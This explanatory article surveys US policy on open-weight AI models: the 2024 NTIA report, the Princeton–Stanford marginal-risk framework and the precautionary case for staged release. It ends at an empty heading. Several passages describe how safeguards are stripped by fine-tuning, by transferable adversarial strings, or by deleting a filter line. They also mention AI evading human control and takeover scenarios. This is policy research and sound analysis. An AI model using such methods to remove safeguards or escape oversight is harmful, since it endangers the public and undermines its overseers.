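# Marginal-risk research and the 2024 NTIA report on open-weight AI models

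## Open model weights and the federal position before the report

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download. Meta, Google, Mistral AI and others have released models this way. Many developers instead keep the weights of their strongest models private and offer access only through a website or a programming interface. Since 2023 the US government has had to consider whether the law should limit open release. In February 2024 researchers led from Princeton and Stanford argued in "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" that governments should judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what closed models and existing technology, such as web search, already pose. On July 30, 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, applied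 a version of that test and advised President Biden not to restrict open weights for the time being.

Is marginal risk the right test for deciding whether to restrict open weights? Did the academics who argued for it change the government's position, or did they give reasons for a decision it would have made anyway?

### What changes when weights become public

A language model computes its reply to a prompt through a very long series of arithmetic operations on the prompt and a set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by running the model on enormous numbers of examples and making small adjustments that improve its answers. Anyone who has the weights and the code that describes how the model fits together can run the model, while others can only send it inputs and read its replies, on whatever terms the developer sets.

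Anyone who holds a model's weights can also change them. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of new examples, takes far less money, skill and computing power than building a model from scratch. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) explains that a user can fine-tune a model to teach it a language its developer neglected, or to remove its safeguards. Developers usually train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but the refusals sit in the same weights as everything else, so more training can remove them, and whoever does it can then share the altered model. People also get past closed models' safeguards with cleverly worded prompts, and NTIA cites research that removed GPT-4's protections by fine-tuning. But a company that runs its own model can watch for these attempts and cut off the user, which it can't do once it has published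 the weights.

The developer also cannot take the weights back. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete the files, but anyone who has already downloaded them can share them by other routes. Mistral AI, a French company, released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent instead of a hosting site. BitTorrent is a file-sharing system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another and no single party has control. The timing of any restriction therefore matters a great deal, because a rule imposed after a release can do little about the model already in circulation.

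The remaining change is privacy, since people who run a model on their own or rented machines don't have to show their data to the developer. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want this, but it also helps people hide misuse from the developer. NTIA notes that the biggest and most heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal tools such as takedown requests can work. When someone runs a small model on a laptop, there is no data centre operator to receive a request.

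Openness is also a matter of degree. Developers can publish the training code and training data as well as the weights, publish the weights alone under a licence that forbids certain uses (which is hard to enforce), or give access to vetted researchers first and the public later. At CDT's *Launch of NTIA's Public Consultation Process* (2023), a panel at the Center for Democracy & Technology in Washington, Elizabeth Seger, of the research organisation GovAI, and Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton doctoral student and later the first author of the Princeton–Stanford paper, both said that the main dangers begin as soon as the weights are released, while many of the benefits require more than the weights. For example, a researcher may need a model's training data to find out why it is biased. Seger and Kapoor agreed on this point, though they would later take rather different positions on open release.

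### Where the government stood in 2023

The first serious political reaction to open weights in Washington concerned a leak. In February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA for download to researchers it had approved, and within days the full model was on BitTorrent. On June 6 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democratic chair and the senior Republican of a Senate subcommittee on technology and the law, sharply criticized the release in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg (US Senate, 2023). They wrote that Meta appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk before release, though it must have expected the model to spread. As an example, they said ChatGPT refused to write a note posing as a son who needs money to get out of trouble, while LLaMA wrote it.

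The senators granted that open models help outsiders find and fix flaws, and that concentrating AI in a few firms could stifle competition, but they thought closed models were easier to update and control "at least at this stage". They asked Meta nine sets of questions but did not ask it to stop. They wanted to know, among other things, whether Meta had any policy on when a model should stay private, for instance because of its size or because it was very good at particular tasks, and whether it had considered giving researchers access through an interface instead.

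Supporters of open-source AI still saw the letter as a threat, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. The timing helps explain why. Three weeks earlier, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told the same subcommittee that he agreed with calls for a new agency to regulate AI. In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley went further and published the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, an outline for legislation that would require companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models to get licences from an independent oversight body. Depending on its terms, a licence requirement could have made open release much harder, but Congress did not enact the framework.

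Meanwhile, the White House was negotiating with companies, and on July 21, 2023 it announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), includes a promise to invest in security to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights". This meant limiting which employees could access the weights, watching for insider threats and storing the files safely, to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release". The promise concerned theft and leaks, so a company could publish its own weights without breaking it.

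The accompanying fact sheet, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), goes a little further. In it the companies agree that weights should be released "only when intended and when security risks are considered". This sets a condition on how a company decides but leaves the decision with the company. The commitments also included safety testing before major public releases, which would apply to open and closed models alike. However, where they mentioned particular models, they applied only to those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then released, so an open model that only matched the leading ones would not have been covered. Eight more companies signed in September, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial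 Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a bridge to government action.

### What Executive Order 14110 did about weights

The government action came on October 30, 2023, when Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It created a legal category, the dual-use foundation model, and the boundaries of that category matter for everything NTIA later did. To qualify, a model must meet all of these conditions:

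- its developer trained it on broad data, generally with self-supervision (learning patterns from raw data without human labels);
- it has at least tens of billions of parameters, a term that for present purposes means weights;
- it is useful across a wide range of contexts;
- it performs very well, or someone could easily modify it to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

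The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to create or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and evading human control through deception. A model stays in the category even if it has safeguards. This is sensible for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards and still use the model's capabilities.

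The size condition has held up less well. NTIA pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about 8 billion parameters, beat the older Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks, although only the older model was big enough to meet the definition. Many image generators, including those used to make non-consensual intimate imagery, are also well below the size threshold.

The order required developers of dual-use foundation models to tell the government who owned and possessed the model weights, how they protected those weights, and how the models performed in safety tests designed to elicit harmful behaviour. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, this requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. None of the order's provisions on AI safety and security limited the release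 of weights, so a developer could still publish them after filing these reports.

Executive Order 14110 left room for a restriction on publishing model weights. Section 4.4 told the Secretary of Homeland Security to study whether AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction, and to recommend ways of regulating or overseeing the "training, deployment, publication, or use" of the models concerned. Section 4.6 dealt directly with open weights. It said that making the weights of a dual-use foundation model widely available can bring "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks", citing the removal of safeguards as an example of a risk. It gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of NTIA and in consultation with the Secretary of State, 270 days to consult the public and send the President a report with policy and regulatory recommendations. The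 consultation had to cover the risks and benefits of open weights and possible ways of managing them, whether voluntary, regulatory or international.

NTIA was a slightly unusual agency to handle a question about bioweapons and cyberattacks. The press release for its report (NTIA, 2024) describes its role as advising the President on telecommunications and information policy, and most of its programmes concern broadband and radio spectrum. NTIA does not regulate AI and had no power to ban or license a model, so its conclusions would be advisory. Its report noted that any restriction would have to rest on existing law, such as the Export Administration Act, or on action by Congress.

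No federal agency appears to have proposed a restriction on open weights by the end of 2023. They were allowed by default, in line with a long-standing policy. NTIA wrote that the government "has tended toward a laissez-faire approach to many new technologies". During 2023, however, restriction became a respectable thing to discuss. Senators were asking about it, and the President had formally requested advice that could have included it. This matters for any claim about the academics' influence, because an agency that recommends leaving open weights alone when nobody in government has drafted a rule against them is keeping the existing policy in place. The academics could still have made a difference by heading off a restriction that was on its way or by changing the terms on which officials would consider one later. But the evidence from 2023 shows only that the government was undecided,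 not that it was about to act.

### The consultation, December 2023 to July 2024

NTIA opened its consultation at the CDT event on December 13, 2023, where its head, Alan Davidson, set out the agency's initial position in *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Alan Davidson on Open Artificial Intelligence Models* (Davidson, 2023). He recalled a venture capitalist saying that nobody would open-source the Manhattan Project. Davidson called that perhaps an extreme way to put it, but accepted that there were real concerns about releasing the most advanced models without safeguards. He also raised the worry that a handful of companies would control access to the technology. "This does not need to be an either-or debate", he said, and NTIA would look for policies that allowed both safety and broad access. Officials often say such things at launches, but the remarks at least show no public leaning towards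 a ban.

NTIA published its formal request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), on February 21, 2024, with comments due by March 27. On March 21, NTIA and the State Department took part in a second event, *Surveying the Future of U.S. Open Foundation Model Policy* (2024), at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. NTIA later said it had held two public events but did not name them. They were probably the CSIS event and the earlier one.

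It received 332 comments. Susan Ariel Aaronson (2025), in *Talking to a Brick Wall*, a critical study of the process, removed duplicates and counted 326:

| Who commented | Comments |
| --- | --- |
| Individuals | 241 |
| Firms | 30 |
| Think tanks, university groups and research institutes | 25 |
| Non-profits and charities | 17 |
| Business or trade associations | 9 |
| Other | 4 |

Most of the commenters seemed to favour open-source AI while worrying about its risks. They weren't representative of the country, and Aaronson faults NTIA for doing little to reach people without a direct stake. She cites a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people in which 23 percent supported open-sourcing powerful AI models and 47 percent opposed it. The poll question mentioned biological weapons and propaganda, as well as the case for spreading AI's benefits, so its wording may have affected the exact figures. But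 the gap between the poll and the comments is wide enough to suggest that the commenters were unusually favourable to open-source AI.

The report's endnotes seem to contradict her other main complaint, that NTIA barely referred to the comments. They quote submissions by name, often at length, and one note quotes seventeen. All seventeen came from organisations or groups of experts, though, so the individuals who sent three-quarters of the comments could reasonably feel that nobody had answered them.

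The 270 days ran out on July 26, 2024. NTIA published its report four days later.

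## The academic case for judging open models by marginal risk

Some academics had made their case before NTIA asked for comments. On December 13, 2023, the day the agency opened its consultation, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) published *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a short brief by ten researchers, including Sayash Kapoor, who spoke at NTIA's launch event that day. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) noted that several studies had linked open foundation models (large, broadly trained models that people can adapt to many uses) to bioweapons, cyberattacks and scam emails. They thought the evidence lacked the comparison with closed models or search engines needed to judge marginal risk.

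They went through the main kinds of misuse and found that the risk added by an open model usually depended on which part of the job is hard for the attacker. The hard part of spreading disinformation is getting it in front of an audience, so a model that writes more of it doesn't help much. Phishing emails do their damage through malware, and browsers and operating systems have several layers of protection against malware, whoever wrote the email. Wikipedia and the US National Academies already publish the sort of information about pathogens that had alarmed people, and an attacker would still need a laboratory and the skill to use it. They were less sure about voice-cloning scams, because a closed service can at least ask for a credit card and trace a recording back to the customer who made it.

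Sexual imagery was the exception. Open image generators had made it much easier to produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and closed models' safeguards worked relatively well against it. But the authors thought it would be a mistake to require licenses for the models that take the most computing power to train, because image generators take far less. The size threshold in Executive Order 14110 similarly leaves out image generators. For most other kinds of misuse, the authors found the weakness of the evidence "striking", but added that weak evidence didn't mean there was no risk.

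The brief called for comparisons but didn't explain how to make them. The 25-author Princeton–Stanford paper that followed on February 27, 2024 provided a method. It drew on workshops at the two universities. Stanford HAI described one workshop as an attempt to address elected officials' questions, including those from Congress about Meta's release of LLaMA.

### Five properties and the benefits they bring

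Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, identify five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones: wider access, deeper customisation, use on people's own hardware, and the developer's inability either to withdraw the model or to monitor its use. They derive both the benefits and the dangers of open models from these properties. Some of the properties are limited in practice. Lack of expertise and the cost of computing still keep some people from using a model that is free to download. Many users also rent access to open models from hosting companies, which know what models they are running, so a developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with the host.

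They put a political benefit first. A company that keeps its model closed decides alone what the model may do for everyone who uses it, which they compare to the power social media platforms have over speech. Anyone who builds a product on an open model can set different rules.

Open models also help people invent things. A company can fine-tune one on its own confidential data, and researchers in Thailand used fine-tuning to build Typhoon, a model that advanced the state of the art in Thai. However, the developers of open models generally don't see how people use them, while closed developers use the conversations and feedback they collect to improve the next version. Users also modify open models in many different directions, which weakens the economies of scale that come from everyone using the same model.

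Access to weights lets scientists study what happens inside a model. It also lets them reproduce results, whereas experiments on a closed model can't be repeated once the company retires it. Some research is impossible with safety filters on. The paper cites a project that simulated online communities, including toxic posts, and needed a model that would write them. But some research requires more than weights, as Kapoor had said at NTIA's launch event, and few open developers publish their training data.

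As evidence on transparency, the paper cites the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores large AI developers on how much they disclose. According to the brief, open developers scored 20 percentage points higher on average than closed ones. Several people, including Bommasani, worked on both the paper and the index. It is also hard to tell from such scores whether releasing weights makes a company more transparent or whether transparent companies are more likely to release weights. The paper concedes that releasing weights makes outside testing possible but doesn't guarantee it. Weights alone also don't reveal where the training data came from, what the labour conditions were or how people are using the model.

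The last benefit is less dependence on a few suppliers. If thousands of products use the same model, a single flaw affects all of them, much as the Meltdown and Spectre flaws of 2018 affected a huge number of computers because so many used the same few processor designs. Open models that users have altered in different ways should fail in more varied ways. They also save smaller firms the cost of training, which the authors estimate at about $6 million for the Llama 2 models, based on 3.3 million hours of processor time at $1.80 an hour. The authors don't expect open weights to reduce the dominance of the few companies that make AI chips and sell computing power.

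These are mostly arguments about what ought to happen, as the authors admit. They describe the economic benefits as largely undocumented and ask competition regulators to measure them. Some of the benefits may never appear if customers care much more about a model's quality than its openness. So in early 2024 there was little evidence for either the benefits or the risks, but the authors built a formal method only for the risks.

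### Six steps from computer security

The method comes from threat modelling, a standard practice in computer security. Engineers first decide whom they are protecting a system from. They then list what each attacker could do, check which defences already exist, and identify the threats that remain. These can be quite different for a bored teenager and a foreign intelligence service, so an argument about whether a system is "secure" usually can't be settled until somebody names the attacker. Kapoor and colleagues thought the argument about open models had the same problem.

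Their framework has six steps. Spear-phishing, in which a scammer writes an email that looks personal to the victim, serves as an example here.

1. Threat identification. The analyst names the misuse, describes how someone would carry it out, and specifies who that would be and what resources they have. This might be a lone scammer with little technical skill who wants people's bank passwords.
2. Existing risk. The analyst works out how much of this harm there is without open models. Scammers were sending such emails long before language models could write them.
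3. Existing defences. These can be technical, such as spam filters and the warnings in web browsers, or legal, such as laws against fraud. The analyst also needs to know how well they work.
4. Evidence of marginal risk. Given the existing risk and defences, the analyst looks for evidence of what open models add. If the filters stop machine-written emails as often as human ones, this may be very little.
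5. Ease of defending against new risks. Defenders will react, so the analyst considers what they could do about any added risk and how hard it would be. They might retrain the filters, perhaps with the help of open models.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions. The analyst states what the conclusion depends on, for instance that writing the email was never the hard part, or that models won't become much cheaper to run.

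The fourth step is the hardest because its result depends on the baseline. The obvious baseline is the world without open models described in the second and third steps, but the authors also allow comparisons with other releases, real or hypothetical, such as the same model offered only through the developer's interface. An open model might save a scammer a lot of time compared with writing every email by hand, but none compared with using ChatGPT. The authors insist that anyone comparing open models with closed ones look at closed models as they really are, including the ways people get around their safeguards.

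Kapoor and colleagues don't attach numbers to the six steps. The result is a reasoned judgement that the marginal risk is, say, low or considerable. Two careful analysts could disagree about that judgement, but they would have a record of where they disagree. In a debate about biological weapons, for example, one researcher might show that an open model gives accurate information about a dangerous virus, and another might reply that the information is already on the internet. Both can be right, but neither has finished the analysis, because the first has described only a threat and the second only the existing risk.

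### Seven studies against the six steps

The authors assessed one existing study for each of seven kinds of misuse. A study qualified if it analysed the misuse and discussed openness, whether or not it compared open models with anything else. They chose Hazell (2023) on spear-phishing, Seger and colleagues (2023) on cyberattacks, Musser (2023) on disinformation, Gopal and colleagues (2023) on biological weapons, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) on voice-cloning scams, Lakatos (2023) on non-consensual intimate imagery, and Thiel and colleagues (2023) on child sexual abuse material. They recorded whether each study dealt with each step fully, partly or not at all.

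| Study | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Marginal risk | Ease of defence | Assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazell, spear-phishing | Full | Partial | None | None | Partial | None |
| Seger and colleagues, cyberattacks | Partial | None | Partial | None | Partial | None |
| Musser, disinformation | Full | Partial | None | None | Partial | Full |
| Gopal and colleagues, biological weapons | Full | None | Partial | None | None | None |
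| Ovadya and Whittlestone, voice cloning | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Lakatos, NCII | Full | Partial | None | Partial | Partial | None |
| Thiel and colleagues, CSAM | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |

Nearly all the studies describe the threat well, but most give little or no evidence of what open models add to it. Hazell, for example, explained how an unskilled scammer could use a language model to write emails, but didn't examine whether the emails would get past the protections in email services and operating systems. Musser calculated how much models reduce the cost of producing propaganda. The authors objected that a propagandist also has to maintain fake accounts and avoid the platforms' moderators, which probably costs much more than the writing.

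The biological study had the most gaps. Gopal and colleagues asked whether people without training could use a model to obtain a virus capable of causing a pandemic. Kapoor and colleagues found no account of how such a person might do this without a model, and no comparison with what is on the internet. The study mentioned some obstacles, such as the small number of researchers who can assemble an influenza virus, but left out controls on raw materials and on machines that make DNA. It also contrasted open models with closed ones that have safeguards, without considering how easily people get around them.

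Thiel and colleagues completed all six steps of the analysis, even though they found that the harm was still rare. In forums where people share CSAM, they found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1 percent of the material. Most of the computer-generated images came from versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, and people had disabled its watermarking. The researchers described three ways such images could add to existing harms. Offenders can train a model on pictures of a child who has already suffered abuse and make new images of that child, moderators and police have to search through more fakes to find children in danger, and people caught with real images can claim they are fake. The researchers also considered possible defences, such as removing known abuse images from the training data, and the limits of each.

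Kapoor and colleagues wrote that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily flawed, but may be insufficient on its own to show that open models increase the risk to society. In the row for NCII, for example, Lakatos's study has two blanks, yet Kapoor and colleagues' own analysis finds that open models have made NCII considerably worse.

The "six out of seven" result also has limits. The authors chose the studies, one per topic, and graded them against a standard that nobody had asked those researchers to meet. Seger and colleagues had written a broad survey of the risks and benefits of open release, but were graded only on its discussion of malware. The table is more useful as a list of missing research than as a measure of how good the field was.

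### First example: finding flaws in software

The authors then applied the framework to two kinds of misuse and described the results as preliminary. The first was using AI to find security flaws in software automatically. The possible attackers range from individual hackers to governments.

The existing risk was already considerable. Defenders have to worry about every flaw, while an attacker needs only one that works. Attackers have also had automated tools for years to help them find weaknesses. These include fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of strange inputs until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing a system's security by attacking it. Defenders use the same kinds of tools to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. They also layer their protections so that one failure doesn't open up the whole system, and many companies pay outsiders who report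 bugs.

Looking for evidence of marginal risk, the authors knew of no case in which a malicious user had succeeded in finding software flaws automatically with an open model. Criminals were advertising AI hacking tools on the dark web, but it wasn't clear that these used open models. The company behind a closed model can monitor what its customers ask, but this makes misuse hard to detect when a security engineer and a criminal may ask exactly the same question. The authors tried one such question by giving ChatGPT and the open model Llama 2 a piece of code from Zephyr, an operating system for small devices, and asking what was wrong with it. The code copied data into a block of memory without checking that it would fit, a well-known mistake that can let an attacker take over a machine. Both models spotted it, though one example doesn't prove much about how they compare in general.

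New defences looked promising. Google had used language models to extend the coverage of its fuzzing tool for open-source software and to explain what suspicious files do. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do, so the authors expected them to gain more from tools that work quickly and at scale. They concluded the marginal risk was low.

The paper listed the large assumptions behind this conclusion: defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools, they would invest in using them, and the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change dramatically as models improved. The conclusion covered only the discovery of flaws. The paper said that writing malware would need a separate analysis, and complained that people tend to lump the two together.

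By 2026 those assumptions were much harder to take for granted. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. Whoever has the closed models therefore gets a head start of some months. *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, an Interconnects newsletter article broadly sympathetic to open models, discusses Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a powerful model that the company first shared privately, and asks how much of the world's important software people can repair in that time and what will never get fixed. If people can't repair enough, the sixth step of the 2024 analysis shows which assumption has failed, and the verdict of low risk no longer holds.

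### Second example: sexual images of real people

The other example was digitally altered NCII. The attackers are mostly ordinary people, acting alone or in groups on services such as Reddit and Telegram, who make sexual images of public figures or people they know.

People had also been making such pictures for years before the models existed, first in Photoshop and later with simple face-swapping software. One automated account on Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Existing defences were poor because the software ran on ordinary computers and had already spread widely. The main protection came from the platforms where people post the images. For example, the non-profit project StopNCII coordinates the removal of known images across several platforms.

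As in the software example, the problem was old, tools already existed and defences were imperfect, but here there was evidence that open models had made the problem worse. Over the previous two years, people had used them to make vast numbers of these images. A user could fine-tune a model to produce pictures of a particular person and share it, and anyone could then make more without the skill that Photoshop requires. The victims included teenage girls in a Spanish town. The comparison with closed models also came out differently, because a company that runs its own image generator can enforce rules against such pictures, while users of an open model can easily get around them.

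The authors also saw no easy defence. They judged that stopping the spread of general-purpose models was no longer feasible, because many of them can run on an iPhone or a MacBook. They thought it was both feasible and right to crack down on models tailored to make NCII, and on the distribution of the images. They were unsure how well new laws would work when people can share pictures anonymously or in encrypted messages. Even if every future model had perfect safeguards, people would keep misusing the ones already released. They concluded that open models posed considerable marginal risk.

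Developers of open models can't monitor users in either case, but this matters much more for nude images of real people than for finding bugs. A company can't easily tell whether a request for help finding a bug is harmful. A request for a nude picture of a named person is much easier to recognise, so a company that can see it can usually refuse it, and publishing the weights gives up that valuable safeguard. The framework therefore gave an unfavourable result for the one harm of the two that was already happening on a large scale. This result is the best evidence in the paper that the framework isn't just a way to justify open models.

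Despite the unfavourable answer, the authors didn't recommend keeping weights private. They aimed their remedies for NCII at the specialised models and the platforms, because the general-purpose models were already widely available. Open models can have added a lot of risk even if restricting them now would hardly reduce it. The test is therefore most useful before a release, when there is usually the least evidence to put into it.

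### What the framework leaves out

The authors list several limits. The framework can't settle whether to release a model, because it can't weigh the marginal risk against the marginal benefits or count what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed. A government could accept every step of the NCII analysis and still decide that the benefits of open image generators outweigh the added risk. It could also accept that an open model adds only a little risk of some catastrophe and still find that risk unacceptable.

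The framework also works only for dangers that somebody has thought of. An analyst can't describe existing defences against a kind of attack nobody has imagined, and the authors acknowledge that they can't account for such "unknown unknowns". Coordination is another problem. If the best way to reduce NCII involves model developers, social media companies and sites such as Civitai, where people share customised image models, an analyst can point this out but can't make them cooperate.

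The framework also excludes AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and gain power for themselves. The authors define marginal risk in terms of intentional misuse by people, and they say in a footnote that they don't consider takeover scenarios, which they describe as speculative. The paper therefore couldn't fully answer the President's question, because Executive Order 14110 named the evasion of human control among the dangers.

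The authors also made a choice about the burden of proof in their advice to policymakers, which is separate from the paper's six steps. They wanted governments to pay for research on the risks that was independent of the companies. If that research reduced the uncertainty and showed that the marginal risk was serious enough, governments could then consider further measures, such as strengthening defences where attacks happen. The authors also warned against rules that open developers would find very hard to obey because they have no control over a model after release, such as making them responsible for everything people do with it or requiring a watermark on every output.

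This puts evidence before intervention, so the existing policy of allowing open release stays in place while evidence is gathered. Someone could accept all six steps of the framework and still reject this part, for example by arguing that developers should have to show that the marginal risk is low before they publish. The framework would work just as well with that rule. Much of the later argument about marginal risk is about who should have to prove what, which the six steps don't settle.

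### How the authors and others used the idea afterwards

The International Conference on Machine Learning published the paper in its proceedings for July 21–27, 2024, a few days before NTIA's report came out. The abstract of the conference version, *Position: On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), used Llama 3 instead of the older Llama 2 as an example of an open model. The main finding was still that current research was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse.

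In September Bommasani and 16 others went further on the burden of proof. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), they wrote that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard, because major laws based on a poor understanding of the danger may do more harm than good. Their argument covered AI policy in general, including policy on closed models. By then, people with a financial interest also supported the idea. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understood AI's marginal risks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a critical paper, quotes both statements as examples of a tendency to delay regulation until more evidence arrives. The academics, though, also proposed ways to produce that evidence.

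Bommasani, Kapoor and eight colleagues followed their Stanford brief with an article of the same title, *Considerations for governing open foundation models*, in *Science* on October 11, 2024. They concentrated on the side effects of regulation. Most proposals didn't mention open models by name, they wrote, but might still burden open developers more than closed ones. They had explained why in the brief. A company that controls its model can promise to cover its customers' copyright costs, and some do, but a developer who has given the weights away can't know what it would be promising to cover. Similarly, users can fine-tune a language model until its watermark disappears. These burdens would matter even if the marginal risk turned out to be high, because a rule that open developers can't comply with would in effect ban open models.

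By July 2025 Bommasani, Percy Liang, Arvind Narayanan and a larger group of researchers were using marginal risk more broadly, to mean the risk that AI of any kind adds beyond that of existing technologies such as search engines. They wanted governments to encourage companies to measure it before releasing a model, and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had raised their own assessments of the biological risk from their latest models. This definition doesn't involve comparing open models with closed ones, and a closed model can also have a high marginal risk. The broader use is reasonable, but it isn't enough by itself to answer the question the President had put to NTIA about open weights.

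Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers assessed what the model would add to existing technology. They gave this more weight than in earlier releases because the company could do little once the weights were out. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports how gpt-oss compared with closed models and with three open models from China: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. This comparison applies the fourth step of the framework, but Kapoor and colleagues started from a world without open models, whereas OpenAI included the open models already available. A new model therefore seems to add less as the existing open models become more capable.

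Few developers seem to have gone even that far. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) assessed how well developers test open-weight models for risks. They applied four criteria of their own to 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) still recommends judging open models by marginal risk, and says that most evaluations don't compare them systematically with closed models or existing tools. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the size of the added risk among the things that remain uncertain, citing the Princeton–Stanford paper.

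## The precautionary case for restricting the most capable open models

A few months before the Princeton–Stanford paper came out, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made a detailed case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* for holding some open models back. They accepted that open-source software and AI had brought large net benefits so far, but worried about models that nobody had built yet. Seger is the GovAI researcher who later spoke at NTIA's launch event. Two co-authors, Julian Hazell and Aviv Ovadya, had also worked on studies that Kapoor and colleagues would grade as incomplete.

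### Models that may be too dangerous to publish

Seger and colleagues define a highly capable model as one that performs well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a person or better. By extreme risks they mean serious physical harm or disruption to things society depends on, such as from a biological weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure. They avoid the usual term "frontier model", which covers whatever is most advanced at the time, because a model could fall well behind the frontier and still be dangerous.

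Seger and colleagues conceded that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached this level, so their case depends on a forecast. They cited Anthropic, which had tested its Claude model with biosecurity experts and reported that a model without safeguards could help someone misuse biology in ways that internet access alone wouldn't. Anthropic called the effect "likely small today" but thought it could become real in two to three years. Seger and colleagues thought it prudent to assume that the next generation of models might be dangerous and to prepare for it.

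Seger and colleagues also responded to an objection from the history of software, where publishing source code has generally helped defenders more than attackers because many people look for flaws and everyone can install the fix. They expected this to work less well for AI. Research into a model's flaws takes a lot of time and money, and there is often no simple fix. Even if the developer produces a safer version, nobody has to install it, and people who want to do harm have good reason to keep the old one.

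A user could switch off Stable Diffusion's safety filter by deleting one line of code. Getting around other safeguards took more work. Researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to find strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests, and the strings also worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Publishing one model can therefore make other companies' closed models less safe. This complicates any comparison of open and closed models, because some of the closed models' weakness may be due to the open ones.

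Seger and colleagues concluded that some models would be "too risky to open-source, at least initially". They expected that developers might safely publish some of these models later, once safety methods had improved and society could cope better with misuse. Until then, they wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities, including any that a user could add by fine-tuning. Where the stakes were high enough, they wanted governments to enforce safety measures, perhaps through licences, fines or liability law.

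### Staged release and structured access

They also proposed alternatives to publishing the weights straight away. In a staged release, the developer gradually gives access to more people, or to more of the model, and monitors what happens at each stage. With structured access, people use a model that the developer controls, without holding the weights. According to RAND's comment, which NTIA quotes, the most common method is a flexible programming interface for researchers, small businesses or the public. Permissions can vary by user, so an auditor might be able to fine-tune a model that everyone else can only prompt.

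OpenAI (2024) told NTIA that it had tried both releasing a model's weights and keeping them private. In 2019 it wasn't sure whether GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, would be useful for things like phishing, so it released a small version first, then larger ones, and published the full weights when it saw no significant misuse. A year later it offered the much more capable GPT-3 only through an interface, which brought in money and let the company change people's access if harmful uses turned up.

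OpenAI's best evidence for keeping control of its models was that, working with Microsoft, it had detected and disrupted several state-linked hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines, where OpenAI couldn't see them. But OpenAI doesn't say how much harm it prevented or whether the hackers moved to another model. It also sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

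Anthony Barrett, who works on AI risk management, wanted developers to combine the two methods. In the comment NTIA quotes, he said they should start with secured or structured access, then publish the weights only if no substantial harm had emerged over a long enough period and they were confident they could manage the risks, including misuse.

Both methods depend on keeping the weights secure during the early stages. Hugging Face's *2024 NTIA Response* (2024) lists Meta's LLaMA as an example of staged release, but the leak ended LLaMA's researchers-only stage within days. Seger and colleagues expected leaks to be frequent, since a model's weights usually fit in a file of less than 256 gigabytes. If users can't fine-tune the model freely during the early stages, the developer also won't find out what they would do with it once they can.

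Structured access can also burden the people it is supposed to help. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told NTIA that academic laboratories had developed and openly published most biological design tools, which are AI models for designing things like proteins. Many of those academics lack the time, money or infrastructure to run an interface.

### How easily users can remove safeguards

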